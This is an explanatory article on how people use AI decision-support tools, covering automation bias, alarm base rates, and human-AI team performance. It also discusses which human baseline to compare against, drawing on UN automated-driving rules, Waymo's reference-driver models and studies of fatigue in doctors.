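# Human oversight of AI decision support: the well-rested-operator benchmark and the failures of human-machine teams

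## How people and automated advice make decisions together

Decision support is software that gives advice, a warning or a prediction to a person who makes the final decision. In hospitals, it marks suspicious areas on scans and warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Pilots, ships' officers, factory inspectors and airport screeners also use it. Some systems apply fixed rules, such as sounding an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. Others, including most of what is now called artificial intelligence (AI), learn from large numbers of examples. A person usually makes the final decision because the software makes mistakes, because the law requires it, or because someone has to answer for the outcome.

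This division of labour may not work. People follow bad advice and reject good advice, and a system that outperforms its users in a test does not always improve their decisions. The test result also depends heavily on the human used for comparison. Software that looks impressive compared with a doctor at the end of a night shift can look mediocre compared with the same doctor after a night's sleep.

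### Four ways to arrange the work

In the simplest arrangement, the system gives its advice before the person judges the case. For example, a radiologist opens a scan that the system has already marked. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), a paper on the design of AI advice, calls this the AI-first workflow and cites evidence that people who work this way feel more confident and decide faster. The drawback is that they never form a view of the case without the advice.

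The system can instead advise after the person has judged. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI systems at once, used the standard laboratory form of this arrangement. Participants read a profile of someone, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and decided again. Researchers can compare the two answers to see how often the advice changed participants' minds, and whether for better or worse. According to *From Evidence to Decision*, asking for a provisional decision first helps reduce reliance on wrong advice. But the person does the whole job before seeing any advice, so this arrangement is a poor way to save time.

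*Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), US Food and Drug Administration guidance on software that detects abnormalities in medical images, distinguishes "second reader" devices, which show their output only after a clinician has read the images unaided, from "concurrent" devices, whose output is available throughout the reading. It recommends testing each type in the way clinicians will use it. If clinicians read the same images in more than one session, it recommends leaving at least four weeks between sessions so that they don't remember the cases.

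A third possibility is a system that stays silent unless it detects an apparent error. With prescribing alerts, for example, the doctor picks a drug and a warning appears only if the software finds a conflict. Here the advice also comes after the doctor's judgement, as real products often mix arrangements. Such systems interrupt people less, but users may take silence for approval when the software has no rule for the problem. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) examined a related design, in which the AI withholds its prediction on cases where showing it might do harm and the clinician is told to decide alone. Withholding reduced the damage from wrong predictions overall, but more real problems went undetected. Evaluations of such designs had assumed that clinicians would respond to a withheld prediction as if no AI were involved. The researchers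 suspected that this assumption was wrong, and the extra misses are consistent with that.

Finally, the system may act while the person monitors it, as with an autopilot or a car that steers and brakes for its driver. This stretches the definition of decision support, since the person decides only whether to step in. It belongs here because the same mistakes occur, often with less time to correct them.

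Software that checks or supplements a judgement that a person is also making is usually called second-opinion AI. The term covers most of the medical and inspection systems, regardless of which opinion comes first.

### How people go wrong with advice

An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a writer types "form" instead of "from", the spell-checker passes over it, and the writer sends the letter with the mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a driver follows a navigation app into a one-way street despite a sign that forbids the turn.

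Complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. For example, a driver whose car beeps near obstacles gradually stops looking over their shoulder when reversing. This habit can last for years without consequences. Automation bias is giving a system's output too much weight relative to other evidence, as when someone leaves their umbrella at home because their phone forecast a dry day, despite black clouds outside the window.

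Researchers distinguish complacency from automation bias in different ways. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes both missed problems and wrongly followed advice to automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, that attention is central to both, and that both affect experts as well as beginners.

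The opposite failing is under-reliance, which means rejecting advice that is right. For example, a driver might ignore a correct warning about a traffic jam because last week's warning was wrong. Under-reliance is easy to overlook because a person who rejects advice seems to be exercising judgement. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared ordinary AI advice with a scheme in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a tiebreaker settles their disagreements. The scheme made more use of the AI's correct answers. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it too rarely. Which failing dominates depends partly on how hard the task is and how much the person knows about AI, according to research reviewed in *Bias in the Loop* (2025).

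In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured both omission and commission errors in one laboratory experiment. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe a list of medicines for each of nine invented patients. Each list contained one drug that would put the patient at risk. The students had no checking software for three of the patients. For another three, the software correctly flagged the dangerous drug. For the remaining three, it missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm over a safe one.

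Without software, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios. A correct alert cut that to 8.3%. When the software failed to show an alert, they missed the drug in 77.8% of scenarios, more often than with no software at all. They also withheld the safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios with a false alarm, compared with 7.4% of those without software. The students made these errors even though the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and had put a drug reference within easy reach.

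The comparison here is with students working unaided, and nobody measured how tired they were. The software was wrong in half of the scenarios in which it ran, a rate that the researchers chose, so the experiment can't tell us how often prescribing software misleads working doctors. Some of the extra misses may also have come from the false alarm, if students dealt with it and then moved on. Still, the figures allow a rough calculation. If students always behaved as they did here, software that caught more than about 41% of dangerous drugs would reduce the total number missed, even though every failure made them less careful than they would have been alone. Faulty advice can cause errors and still be worth having. (The calculation leaves out the patients who go without a safe drug.)

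### What an alarm is worth when problems are rare

A detection system's sensitivity is the share of real problems that it flags, and its specificity is the share of problem-free cases that it does not flag. Users cannot judge from these two numbers alone how likely a particular alarm is to be correct, because that also depends on how common the problem is.

If a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reviews 1,000 cases, 10 of which contain a real problem, it flags 9 of the 10 problems. It also flags 10% of the 990 problem-free cases, or 99 false alarms.

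| | Real problem | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 alarms are right, or about 8%. If *p* is the share of cases that contain a problem, the general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

In this example *p* is 0.01. If it were 0.5, the same software's alarms would be right 90% of the time. This matters for reading test results, because the FDA permits manufacturers to test on collections with extra diseased cases. It allows this because a trial of a rare disease in ordinary practice may need an impractically large number of patients. The FDA warns that this enrichment will probably also change how the human readers perform. Better specificity helps a great deal when problems are rare. With *p* at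 0.01, raising specificity to 99% cuts the false alarms from 99 to about 10, and nearly half of all alarms are then right.

Each kind of human error involves different cases in the table. The single unflagged problem becomes an omission error if the person misses it too. Each of the 99 false alarms could lead to a commission error. Under-reliance can cause the person to dismiss any of the 9 correct alarms. Someone who has dismissed eleven false alarms for every true one may well dismiss the next without looking. Ignoring warnings because too many have proved unimportant is known as alert fatigue.

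Complacency concerns the 892 unflagged cases. Skipping the check does no harm in 891 of them, so whether skipping is complacent depends on how serious the remaining one is. A tumour might justify 892 careful inspections, though a scratch on a phone case perhaps doesn't. Automation bias can affect any case in the table, by drawing the person towards the system's answer when their own evidence points the other way. The system is right in 900 of the 1,000 cases, which is part of why the habit of following it is hard to break.

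### Better than whom?

The claim that a system "works" can mean that the system does better than the person, that the person with the system's advice does better than the person alone, or that the person with the system's advice does better than the system alone. One of these can be true while another is false, yet people often present evidence for one as evidence for another.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a laboratory experiment in which online workers did several tasks with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy, 73%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the pair 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%. The advice helped people in both tasks, but the AI alone was more accurate than the pair on the hotel reviews, so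 anyone who cared only about accuracy would have done better to use its answers there. Of these two tasks, only the bird task showed complementarity, which means that a person and a system together do better than either does alone.

A person working with an AI commonly does better than the person alone but not better than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, a standard measure that is roughly the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Pairs beat people alone by 0.53, a medium-sized gain. In the 171 results where the experimenters had also tested the AI by itself, pairs scored 0.35 below whichever of the two was better alone. The 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds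 of AI, found the same pattern, with a gain of 0.64 and a shortfall of 0.23.

These averages call for caution because AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, with only small human checks, and few experiments tested the AI alone. Results also varied greatly between experiments. In the 2024 data, pairs performed better than either member alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but worse than the system alone when the system was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the advice.

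The right comparison depends on the decision at hand. If law or prudence requires a person to stay in charge, a hospital needs to know whether the person and the system together do better than the person alone. If it is considering whether the person's check adds anything, it needs to know whether the pair does better than the system alone. Which errors matter more also affects what counts as better. Suppose that a person working through the 1,000 cases above finds 8 of the 10 problems and raises 50 false alarms, while the system finds 9 and raises 99. Whether the system is better depends on how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm. Overall accuracy can't settle this, because software that never flagged anything would be right in 99% of these cases.

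"The person" is also ambiguous. It may mean a competent, attentive and rested human doing the same task. The rested-operator benchmark requires a system to do at least as well as that human. The phrase is descriptive rather than an established term, though vehicle safety rules contain something close to it. "The person" may also mean the people who now do the job, under their real hours and workload. Their performance is the working baseline. Suppose an inspector finds 9 faults in 10 when fresh and 7 in 10 at the end of a night shift. Software that finds 8 in 10 beats the working baseline on that shift but fails the rested-operator benchmark.

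Many experiments measure neither of these cleanly. The FDA generally recommends comparing clinicians who use a device with clinicians who don't, and choosing readers who represent its intended users. That is close to a working baseline in skill. But the FDA also acknowledges that a laboratory can hardly reproduce clinical conditions. A volunteer reading scans for a study may be fresher or more careful than the same doctor at work. This difference affects the pair as much as the comparison, because on the night shift a tired inspector has to catch the software's mistakes.

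## The rested, attentive driver in vehicle safety rules

Regulators have defined the competent human driver in numbers. UN rules for automated cars specify how far another car can drift before an attentive driver notices, how long that driver takes to brake, and how hard. These systems drive the car rather than advise a driver, so they are not decision support. But their makers, like the makers of any advisory tool, must decide which human the system has to match, and they have had to define that human precisely enough to simulate on a computer.

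A separate United Nations regulation on driver assistance covers cars that steer and brake while the driver watches. Under it, the driver remains responsible and must monitor the road and the system at all times.

### From motorway lanes to driverless cars

UN Regulation 157 came into force on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway and can prompt the person in the driver's seat to take over. The regulation at first limited these systems to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, records the amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h. Under the regulation's text, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

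On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum extended the approach to fully driverless vehicles by adopting Regulation 185 and a matching global technical regulation, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Both require a system to be free of unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) had described as a central principle of the January draft.

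The rules have two texts because they fall under two treaties. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to that agreement on 30 July that the regulation will be adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. The global technical regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. Members of the 1998 agreement are expected to start the process of bringing some or all of the text into national law, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a request for comments from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

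The 2026 rules rely less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. Japan's representative, whose remarks appear in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after sale and a "safety case", which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough. That leaves open who the competent and careful driver is. The draft official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls this driver a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply it. They should take national differences into account and, if they use data on real drivers, select and process it appropriately. They may compare the system with a reference driver, use an approach based on behaviour (presumably by setting out what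 competent driving looks like and checking for it), or combine the two, and the draft does not presume that any of these approaches is better than another.

The guidance could still change, since the forum will not consider adopting it before March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). If this wording survives, two manufacturers could meet the same requirement while assuming quite different human drivers. Regulation 157 could rely on three motorway emergencies, but the guidance allows more latitude because no list that short would cover city driving.

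### A competent driver in numbers

The three emergencies are another car cutting in, a car ahead leaving the lane and revealing an obstacle, and a car ahead braking suddenly. In each case, Regulation 157 requires the system to avoid preventable crashes, meaning those that a simulated competent and careful driver could have avoided. The regulation offers two models of that driver as guidance.

One of the simulated drivers reacts after fixed delays. When another car cuts in, the first delay starts once that car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, which the regulation takes to be the limit of normal wandering. The simulated driver needs 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to begin braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²), an emergency stop on a road with good grip. This driver never steers, and brakes only if the cars would otherwise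 collide within 2 s.

Suppose that a car travelling at 100 km/h is cut off by one travelling at a steady 70 km/h. The gap between them closes at 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s, and the driver must lose that difference in speed before the gap runs out. If *v* is the closing speed and *t* is the delay before braking, then:

gap needed = *v* × *t* + distance closed while braking builds up + (remaining closing speed)² ÷ (2 × 7.6)

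The table compares the model's driver with one who takes 0.85 s longer to start braking, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| | Model driver | Slower driver |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before braking | 1.15 s | 2.00 s |
| Gap closed during the delay | 9.6 m | 16.7 m |
| Gap closed while braking builds up | 4.5 m | 4.5 m |
| Gap closed at full braking | 2.4 m | 2.4 m |
| Gap needed when the risk first shows | 16.5 m | 23.6 m |

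At 100 km/h a car covers either distance in less than a second. If the gap is 20 m, the model's driver avoids the crash with about 3.5 m to spare. The driver who reacts more slowly hits the back of the other car while still going about 26 km/h faster than it.

Below 16.5 m even the model's driver crashes, so the regulation does not require the system to avoid the collision, although regulators still expect automated systems to avoid some of these crashes. Above 23.6 m both drivers avoid a crash. Between the two distances, a crash counts as preventable only because the comparison driver is alert. If regulators had modelled the slower driver, an automated car that crashed at 20 m would have met the standard. This range widens as the difference in speed between the cars grows. If the other car were doing 40 km/h, the same 0.85 s delay would make the range about 14 m wide.

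The other model uses fuzzy logic, which measures degrees of risk instead of applying a single yes-or-no threshold. It first checks whether the other car is on course to enter the lane before the automated car has passed. If so, it rates the danger on two scales from 0 to 1, one for an uncomfortable gap and one for an imminent collision. After a reaction time of 0.75 s, it brakes in proportion to these ratings, at up to 4 m/s² for discomfort and up to 6 m/s² in an emergency.

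The two models are supposed to represent the same competent and careful driver, but they can behave very differently in the same traffic. At the speeds in the example, the regulation's formulas make the fuzzy model ease off at a gap of more than 90 m, provided the other car is already moving across. The fixed-delay model does nothing until the gap is below 17 m, because of its 2-second rule.

### The models against real drivers

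Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, found no published test of either model on real crashes or near-crashes, so they carried one out. They took 38 near-crashes from the recordings of a US study that had fitted cameras and sensors to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each one, another car cut in abruptly and the driver braked in time. They reconstructed each event on a computer, removed the driver's braking so that the car kept its speed, and let each model take over. With no braking, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

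The fixed-delay model braked in 34 of the events. In 27 of those (79%), it braked later than the real driver had, and the median difference across the 34 was half a second. It crashed three times, in situations where the volunteers had avoided a crash. The fuzzy model never crashed. It braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 s, and in five events it braked earlier by more than 2 s. In one case it braked for a car still two lanes away.

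Olleja and colleagues traced the three crashes to how the fixed-delay model detects a cut-in. Detection depends only on how far the other car has moved sideways, not how fast, and the model then applies the same 1.15 s delay however urgent the situation is. In all three crashes the other car was moving sideways quickly. The regulation gives no source or reasons for its delay values, though Japan's car manufacturers' association has published some background on them.

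The people in this comparison were not chosen for their skill. Two-thirds were under 35, and the researchers thought the group probably drove no better than average, and perhaps worse. The method may still make them look better than they were, because the sample left out events in which distraction had played a part. It also left out crashes, but only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes, so this can't matter much. The timing may favor the humans slightly too, because they were counted as reacting once they decelerated at just 0.2 m/s², which a driver can probably reach by lifting a foot off the accelerator. This may explain some of the half-second, but it is unlikely to explain the crashes.

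The fixed-delay model reacts more slowly than ordinary drivers, so a regulator who relied on it would excuse an automated car for crashes that fairly average people avoid. The fuzzy model errs in the other direction. It is more sensitive, but it also brakes for drifts that a competent driver would rightly ignore. It may therefore avoid crashes that no human could have prevented, which would hold automated systems to a higher standard than any competent human could meet. The study covered only 38 events, all of them cut-ins, so it doesn't show how either model performs in the other two emergencies. But it does show that a regulation can label a model "competent and careful" without anyone having checked it against how people drive in emergencies.

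### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, has built its own model driver for comparison, called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict). *Benchmarking AV Safety*, a Waymo paper, defines this driver as one who is neither sleepy nor intoxicated and who watches the road ahead throughout an emergency, which is close to a literal version of the rested-operator benchmark.

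NIEON measures reaction time from the moment events depart from what the driver expected, which Waymo describes as surprise, and the delay depends on how quickly the surprise builds. Like real people, the simulated driver responds faster when the car ahead brakes hard than when danger develops gradually. This addresses the weakness that Olleja and colleagues found in the fixed-delay model.

To test its automated system against NIEON, a model of an attentive human driver, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. It then ran simulations in which either NIEON or the Waymo system replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and cut the risk of serious injury by 84%, while the Waymo system avoided 75% and cut the risk by 93%.

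Waymo wanted a model because the real drivers in these fatal crashes had all failed to avoid the collision, and some may have been drunk, drowsy or distracted, so outperforming them proves little. Beating NIEON is a better result. Still, both percentages are whole eighths, which suggests a small set of crashes. If there were 16, for instance, the system's lead over the model would be two crashes. The comparison also leaves out crashes that the Waymo system avoided by staying out of conflicts entirely, for example by slowing early to let another car turn. Waymo counts these as more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions, so the published lead probably understates the system's advantage in these scenarios.

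In June 2026 Waymo introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON. NIEON mainly models when a person reacts, while ReD also models whether the person brakes, swerves or does both. It is based on research by Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*.

The simulated driver repeatedly predicts several paths the other car might take, giving more weight to those that obey the rules of the road, and checks its own plan against them. The worse the plan looks, the faster surprise accumulates, and when the total crosses a threshold the driver makes a new plan. The new plan balances the danger of a collision against hard braking, loss of speed and leaving the lane. In one simulation, the driver took 1.4 s to respond when the car ahead braked suddenly: 0.6 s to perceive the braking, 0.6 s to accumulate enough surprise,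 and 0.2 s to move a foot to the brake. With a shorter gap and higher speeds, the perception step fell to about 0.2 s.

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human data from three kinds of emergency. They adjusted its settings by hand to fit two of them, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the lane. They kept those settings for the third, in which a car turns into the driver's path at a junction. The oncoming-car data came from a driving simulator in Leeds, with 21 or 22 human responses in each version of the event. When the other car came across at a steep or a shallow angle, most people avoided it. At a medium angle, most of them crashed. The model reproduced this pattern, crashing in 82% of the medium-angle runs. It was less accurate on the timing of steering, and at the shallow angle it typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

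The simulated driver's crashes are a strength, because a realistic human standard has to fail where humans fail. But its crash rate depends heavily on the settings. At the medium angle, the rate fell from 82% to 52% when the simulated driver could consider ten times as many possible plans. Someone has to decide which version represents a competent driver. Matching the simulator data answers that question only if the volunteers in the simulator were competent and careful, not just typical people who were paying attention.

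### Is this a fair standard?

Waymo itself writes that a driver who is always attentive "simply does not exist in the human population". A critic could reasonably ask why a machine should have to beat someone imaginary. One answer is that nobody wants to reproduce the lapses in human driving. Most people are rested and attentive some of the time, and how well they can drive then is a fair measure of what the task allows. A computer doesn't get sleepy, so there is little reason to make the same allowance for it that we make for people. The objection is stronger when the standard decides whether a system may be used at all. A car that fell short of NIEON could still be safer than the people now on the road, and keeping it off the road would then lead to more deaths. The choice between an ideal human baseline and an actual one also arises in medicine.

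The more awkward problem is that Waymo built the benchmark, ReD, that it uses to assess its own cars. Four of the underlying paper's seven authors work there. If the draft UN guidance survives, other manufacturers will be able to do much the same. This matters even if a developer is honest, since it can settle on the version of the model that its car happens to beat.

In Waymo's favour, the other three authors are at Delft University of Technology, and *Nature Communications* has published the work. The company has released the research code under a licence that allows outside researchers to use it for benchmarking but not commercially. It is also working with regulators and SAE, an engineering standards body, to agree on how to use such models. These safeguards let outsiders check the work, but they don't ensure that anyone will. The record of Regulation 157 suggests that official adoption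 is no substitute for such checks. Its fixed-delay model had UN backing, yet three academics used near-crash recordings to show that it braked too late. An independent test of ReD on real emergencies, like the one Olleja and colleagues ran, would do more for its credibility than another endorsement.

Another objection is that these comparisons begin with another road user doing something dangerous, so they measure how well the system copes with known kinds of trouble. They can't reveal errors that no human would make, such as stopping suddenly for a shadow or mistaking a face on a poster for a pedestrian. A system could outperform NIEON in every reconstructed crash and still cause kinds of crashes that don't appear in any record of human accidents.

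The best reply is that nobody proposes to approve a car on this evidence alone. Regulation 157 also requires manufacturers to show that the system is safe when components fail or sensors miss something. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists what the 2026 rules add, including audited safety management, track tests, trials on real roads and continuous monitoring after sale. Monitoring is the most likely of these to catch strange errors, but only after they have happened. The difficulty may grow as manufacturers turn to systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan raised this with the UN drafting group in October 2026 because it is hard to see how such a system reaches a decision or why it fails. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the new rules in *First UN Global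 Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

### From driving to advising

Some of this carries over directly to advisory software. A claim that a diagnostic tool performs "as well as a doctor" is hard to check until someone specifies the doctor as closely as Regulation 157 specifies its driver, including how much time and what information the doctor has. Evaluators then need to test that specification against real people on difficult cases, because routine ones may not expose its faults. It also helps to know which errors a competent, rested person would have made too, so that evaluators don't penalize the tool for failing at impossible cases or give it credit for handling easy ones.

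The assumption that the system's performance determines the outcome does not carry over from automated driving to AI decision support. An automated car brakes by itself, but advice affects the outcome only through the person who receives it.

Suppose that the car in the braking example could only sound a warning. If its designers timed the warning for the alert driver in the model, it could come as late as a 16.5 m gap, assuming that people react to a buzzer as fast as to the danger itself. The driver who is 0.85 s slower needs the warning at 23.6 m, so it would come too late for them, although the system had detected the danger as well as any rested human could. An earlier warning would help, but the system would then have to judge the other car's movement sooner, when it is harder to tell a cut-in from ordinary drifting, and more of its warnings would be false.

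## Doctors on long shifts: which human should a tool be compared with?

The slower driver in the last example was invented, but lost sleep does slow people down. *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving* (2020) compared how people drove in a simulator when rested, short of sleep or drunk. Lack of sleep added 0.63 s to combined reaction times for braking and changing lanes, while alcohol added 0.12 s. Coffee made the sleepy drivers feel less impaired, although their driving got worse.

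The effect of sleep loss depends on the task, so a developer who wants to compare a tool with "a doctor" needs to know how much worse a tired doctor performs that task than a rested one. Hospitals are a good place to find out, because researchers there have randomly assigned doctors to longer and shorter shifts and counted their errors.

### What lost sleep does to performance

The effects of fatigue can be compared with those of alcohol at the drink-driving limit. For *Development of Measures of Fatigue*, Williamson, Feyer and colleagues (2000) kept 39 Australians awake for 28 hours. Twenty were long-haul lorry drivers, and most of the others had different jobs in road transport or the army. In a separate session, they drank measured doses of alcohol, up to a blood level of about 0.1%, twice the Australian driving limit. In both sessions they repeatedly took computer tests of skills such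 as reacting quickly, tracking a target and watching a display for rare events.

After 17 to 19 hours awake, people did as badly on most of the tests as they had at the legal blood alcohol limit of 0.05%. After 18 to 20 hours, they did as badly as they had at 0.1%. These conditions are not extreme, since someone who gets up at 6 a.m. has been awake for 17 hours by 11 p.m.

The figures look more precise than they are. The averages include only people whose scores dropped to the alcohol level at some point between about 13 and 23 hours awake, and on some measures fewer than half did. Averages of times within that window tend to fall near its middle, 18 hours. This may be why doubling the alcohol corresponded to only about one more hour without sleep. Performance did clearly decline, with response speed on the watching test falling by 57% between seven in the evening and five in the morning.

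Sleep loss had no effect on the visual search and logical reasoning tests, although alcohol made people less accurate on both. The worst declines came in tests of passive attention. If this carries over to real work, a tired person can still think through a problem that a tool has pointed out, but is much less able to guard against omission errors, which requires watching for the rare problem the tool has missed.

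*Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* (2014) cites an analysis of 60 studies in which doctors in training scored 1.5 standard deviations lower after a day or so without sleep. A drop of that size would put a typical doctor in about the bottom 7% of rested doctors. But most of the tests were done in laboratories, and the paper's main argument is that researchers should not treat them as evidence of harm to patients.

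A newer study, *Benchmarking Fatigue in United States Helicopter Air Ambulance Pilots* (Baumgartner, Durham and colleagues, 2026), followed 120 pilots at work through seven consecutive 12-hour duties, with three days of measurements before and after. The pilots took a five-minute reaction test several times a day. By the fourth day on duty they were significantly slower than on the first, and by the sixth they had about 44% more lapses (responses that took over half a second). Their own ratings of fatigue and sleepiness stayed about the same overall, although those who switched from day to night duty partway through reported feeling worse.

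The slowing was small, about a hundredth of a second on a typical response, and nobody measured whether it affected the flying. Some of it may not have been fatigue, because reactions were slowest in the days after the duty period, when the pilots were sleeping more again. Baumgartner and colleagues interpret this as fatigue that persists into recovery, but people may also try less hard at a dull test after taking it for two weeks. Either way, the flat ratings suggest that recruiting "rested" volunteers by asking them how they feel may bring in people who are tired.

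In radiology, the gap between day and night performance is often modest. In *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (2025), the rate of major discrepancies (serious disagreements between a first report and a later review) was 0.13% on day shifts and 0.14% overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and CT. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, it rose from 0.15% by day to 0.23% overnight. At the hospital described in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025), seniors corrected emergency reports no more often at night than by day. Its night readers handled about 20 reports an hour instead of 26, worked at most 12 hours in a row and had 24 hours off before a night shift. Because they had both a lighter workload and more rest, we can't tell which of the two helped.

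### Why two trials of shorter shifts disagree

*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) reports a randomised trial in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital. Interns (first-year doctors) worked three weeks on each of two schedules. The traditional schedule was 77 to 81 hours a week, with shifts of up to 34 hours. The other was 60 to 63 hours a week, with shifts capped at about 16 hours. Physicians followed the interns day and night to record mistakes, and two other physicians, who did not know which schedule the intern was on, judged each mistake.

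Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days (one patient in the unit for one day) on the traditional schedule and 100.1 on the shorter one. Serious diagnostic errors fell from 18.6 to 3.3 per 1,000 patient-days, but those rates are based on 24 errors and 3 errors, so the exact ratio means little. "Serious" here includes errors that could have done harm but didn't, often because a nurse or a senior doctor stepped in. Preventable injuries across the two units were almost identical on both schedules, but the trial was too small to detect a moderate difference.

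A larger trial called ROSTERS, which ran in six American children's intensive care units from 2013 to 2017, found the opposite. Each unit spent eight months on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months on one with shifts of at most 16 hours, in random order. On the shorter shifts, the doctors, who were in their second or third year of training, slept nearly four hours more a week and did better on tests of alertness, but they made serious errors more often.

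| | Boston trial | ROSTERS |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 2, in one hospital | 6, in different hospitals |
| Staffing on the shorter shifts | 4 interns instead of 3 | Each unit made its own arrangements |
| Patients per doctor | About the same on both schedules | Rose from 6.7 to 8.8 |
| Serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, long shifts | 136.0 | 79.0 |
| Serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, shorter shifts | 100.1 | 97.1 |

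After statistical adjustment, the error rate in ROSTERS was 53% higher on the shorter shifts. The most likely reason is the heavier patient load, shown in the third row. Boston added an intern so that shorter hours would not mean more patients for each doctor. In ROSTERS, hours fell by about a tenth and the patient load rose by nearly a third. Errors increased at the three hospitals where doctors already had the most patients, and fell at the one where they had the fewest.

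That explanation is plausible but unproven. When the ROSTERS researchers adjusted for patient load, the shorter schedule appeared to cut errors by 46%, cut them by 26% or raise them by 32%, depending on how they made the adjustment. Results also ranged from a 76% fall in errors at one hospital to an almost sixfold rise at another, so other local factors were probably at work. One candidate is handing patients from one doctor to the next, when information can get lost. Shorter shifts brought more of these handovers at all six hospitals, but only three got worse, and Boston had more handovers too.

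Neither trial included a fully rested doctor. Landrigan and colleagues acknowledged that even their shorter shifts caused more lapses of attention than one would expect in rested people. The shorter schedule in both trials was still roughly 60 hours a week. *Burnout and fatigue amongst internal medicine residents* cites a study of more than 4,800 doctors in training in which the risk of error and injury began to rise above 48 hours a week and doubled above 60. That study relied on self-reported errors, which is a weakness if tired people misjudge their own performance, as the pilots seem to have done.

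The evidence on whether shorter shifts reduce patient deaths is inconclusive. Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025), in *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, reviewed 108 studies, only eight of them randomised trials. Across all the studies of shifts capped at 16 hours or less, the odds of a patient dying within 30 days were 16% lower. But most of these studies compared different periods or groups of hospitals without random assignment, and medicine improves over time regardless of shift length. The two randomised trials that measured deaths found no benefit. In non-surgical specialties, the apparent benefit of shorter shifts in general disappeared when Daitch and colleagues excluded studies spanning more than five years.

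There is strong laboratory evidence that lost sleep impairs people, but a good human comparison depends on more than rest. A rested doctor with nine patients may do worse than a tired one with seven. The rested-operator benchmark therefore has to specify a caseload, and ideally how much the operator knows about each case, because otherwise nobody can predict how well that operator would perform.

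A tool's benefit also depends on caseload. A trial may show that software reduces errors when each reader handles 20 scans an hour. If the hospital then raises the target to 26 because readers now have help, the trial no longer reflects conditions there. ROSTERS illustrates how an employer can give staff something useful but cancel the benefit by changing their workload at the same time.

### Five possible standards

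The average worker is the easiest standard to apply. Developers use it when they report that their software matched the mean score of a panel of doctors. A tool that good would outperform roughly half the profession, and its advice might help those doctors. But it could also worsen the decisions of the better half if they defer to it.

The working baseline is narrower because it covers only the people who now do the job at a particular hospital. Its defenders argue that a hospital's existing staff treat its patients, so any improvement on their current performance is worth having.

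The UN rules for automated vehicles and Waymo's driver models support the rested-operator benchmark. Employers have a further reason to use it, because they can reduce fatigue and so shouldn't treat fatigue as normal when they judge a machine.

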